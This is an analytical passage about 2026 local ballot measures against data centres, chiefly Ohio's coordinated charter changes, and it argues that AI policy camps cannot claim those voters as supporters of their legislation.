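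Part of Ohio's opposition to large data centres was a coalition, or close to one. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, helped ten cities and villages try to change their charters to restrict the centres, and all ten succeeded. Several measures in the state got 70% of the vote or more. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury chose the same 25-megawatt limit, which suggests that they worked from a shared draft.

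There is much less sign of coordination between states. The measures differed, and the reasons people gave were mostly local. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and describes a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. These groups may learn from one another, but people in Illinois could vote for a moratorium without anyone in Ohio agreeing to it. The national result looks like separate local opposition with an organised core in Ohio.

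The score of 40 to 1 also exaggerates how lopsided a national vote would be, because such questions tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry. The anger is real in Ohio, where 71% of respondents in a poll cited by Trapnell favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

Neither AI camp should count these voters as supporters of its legislation. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity prices hasn't taken a position on incident reporting or biased hiring software. The American Infrastructure Alliance is preparing to offer such voters cheaper power, jobs and tax revenue in seven states, including Ohio. If the offer is good enough, many could accept it without giving up anything they had asked for.
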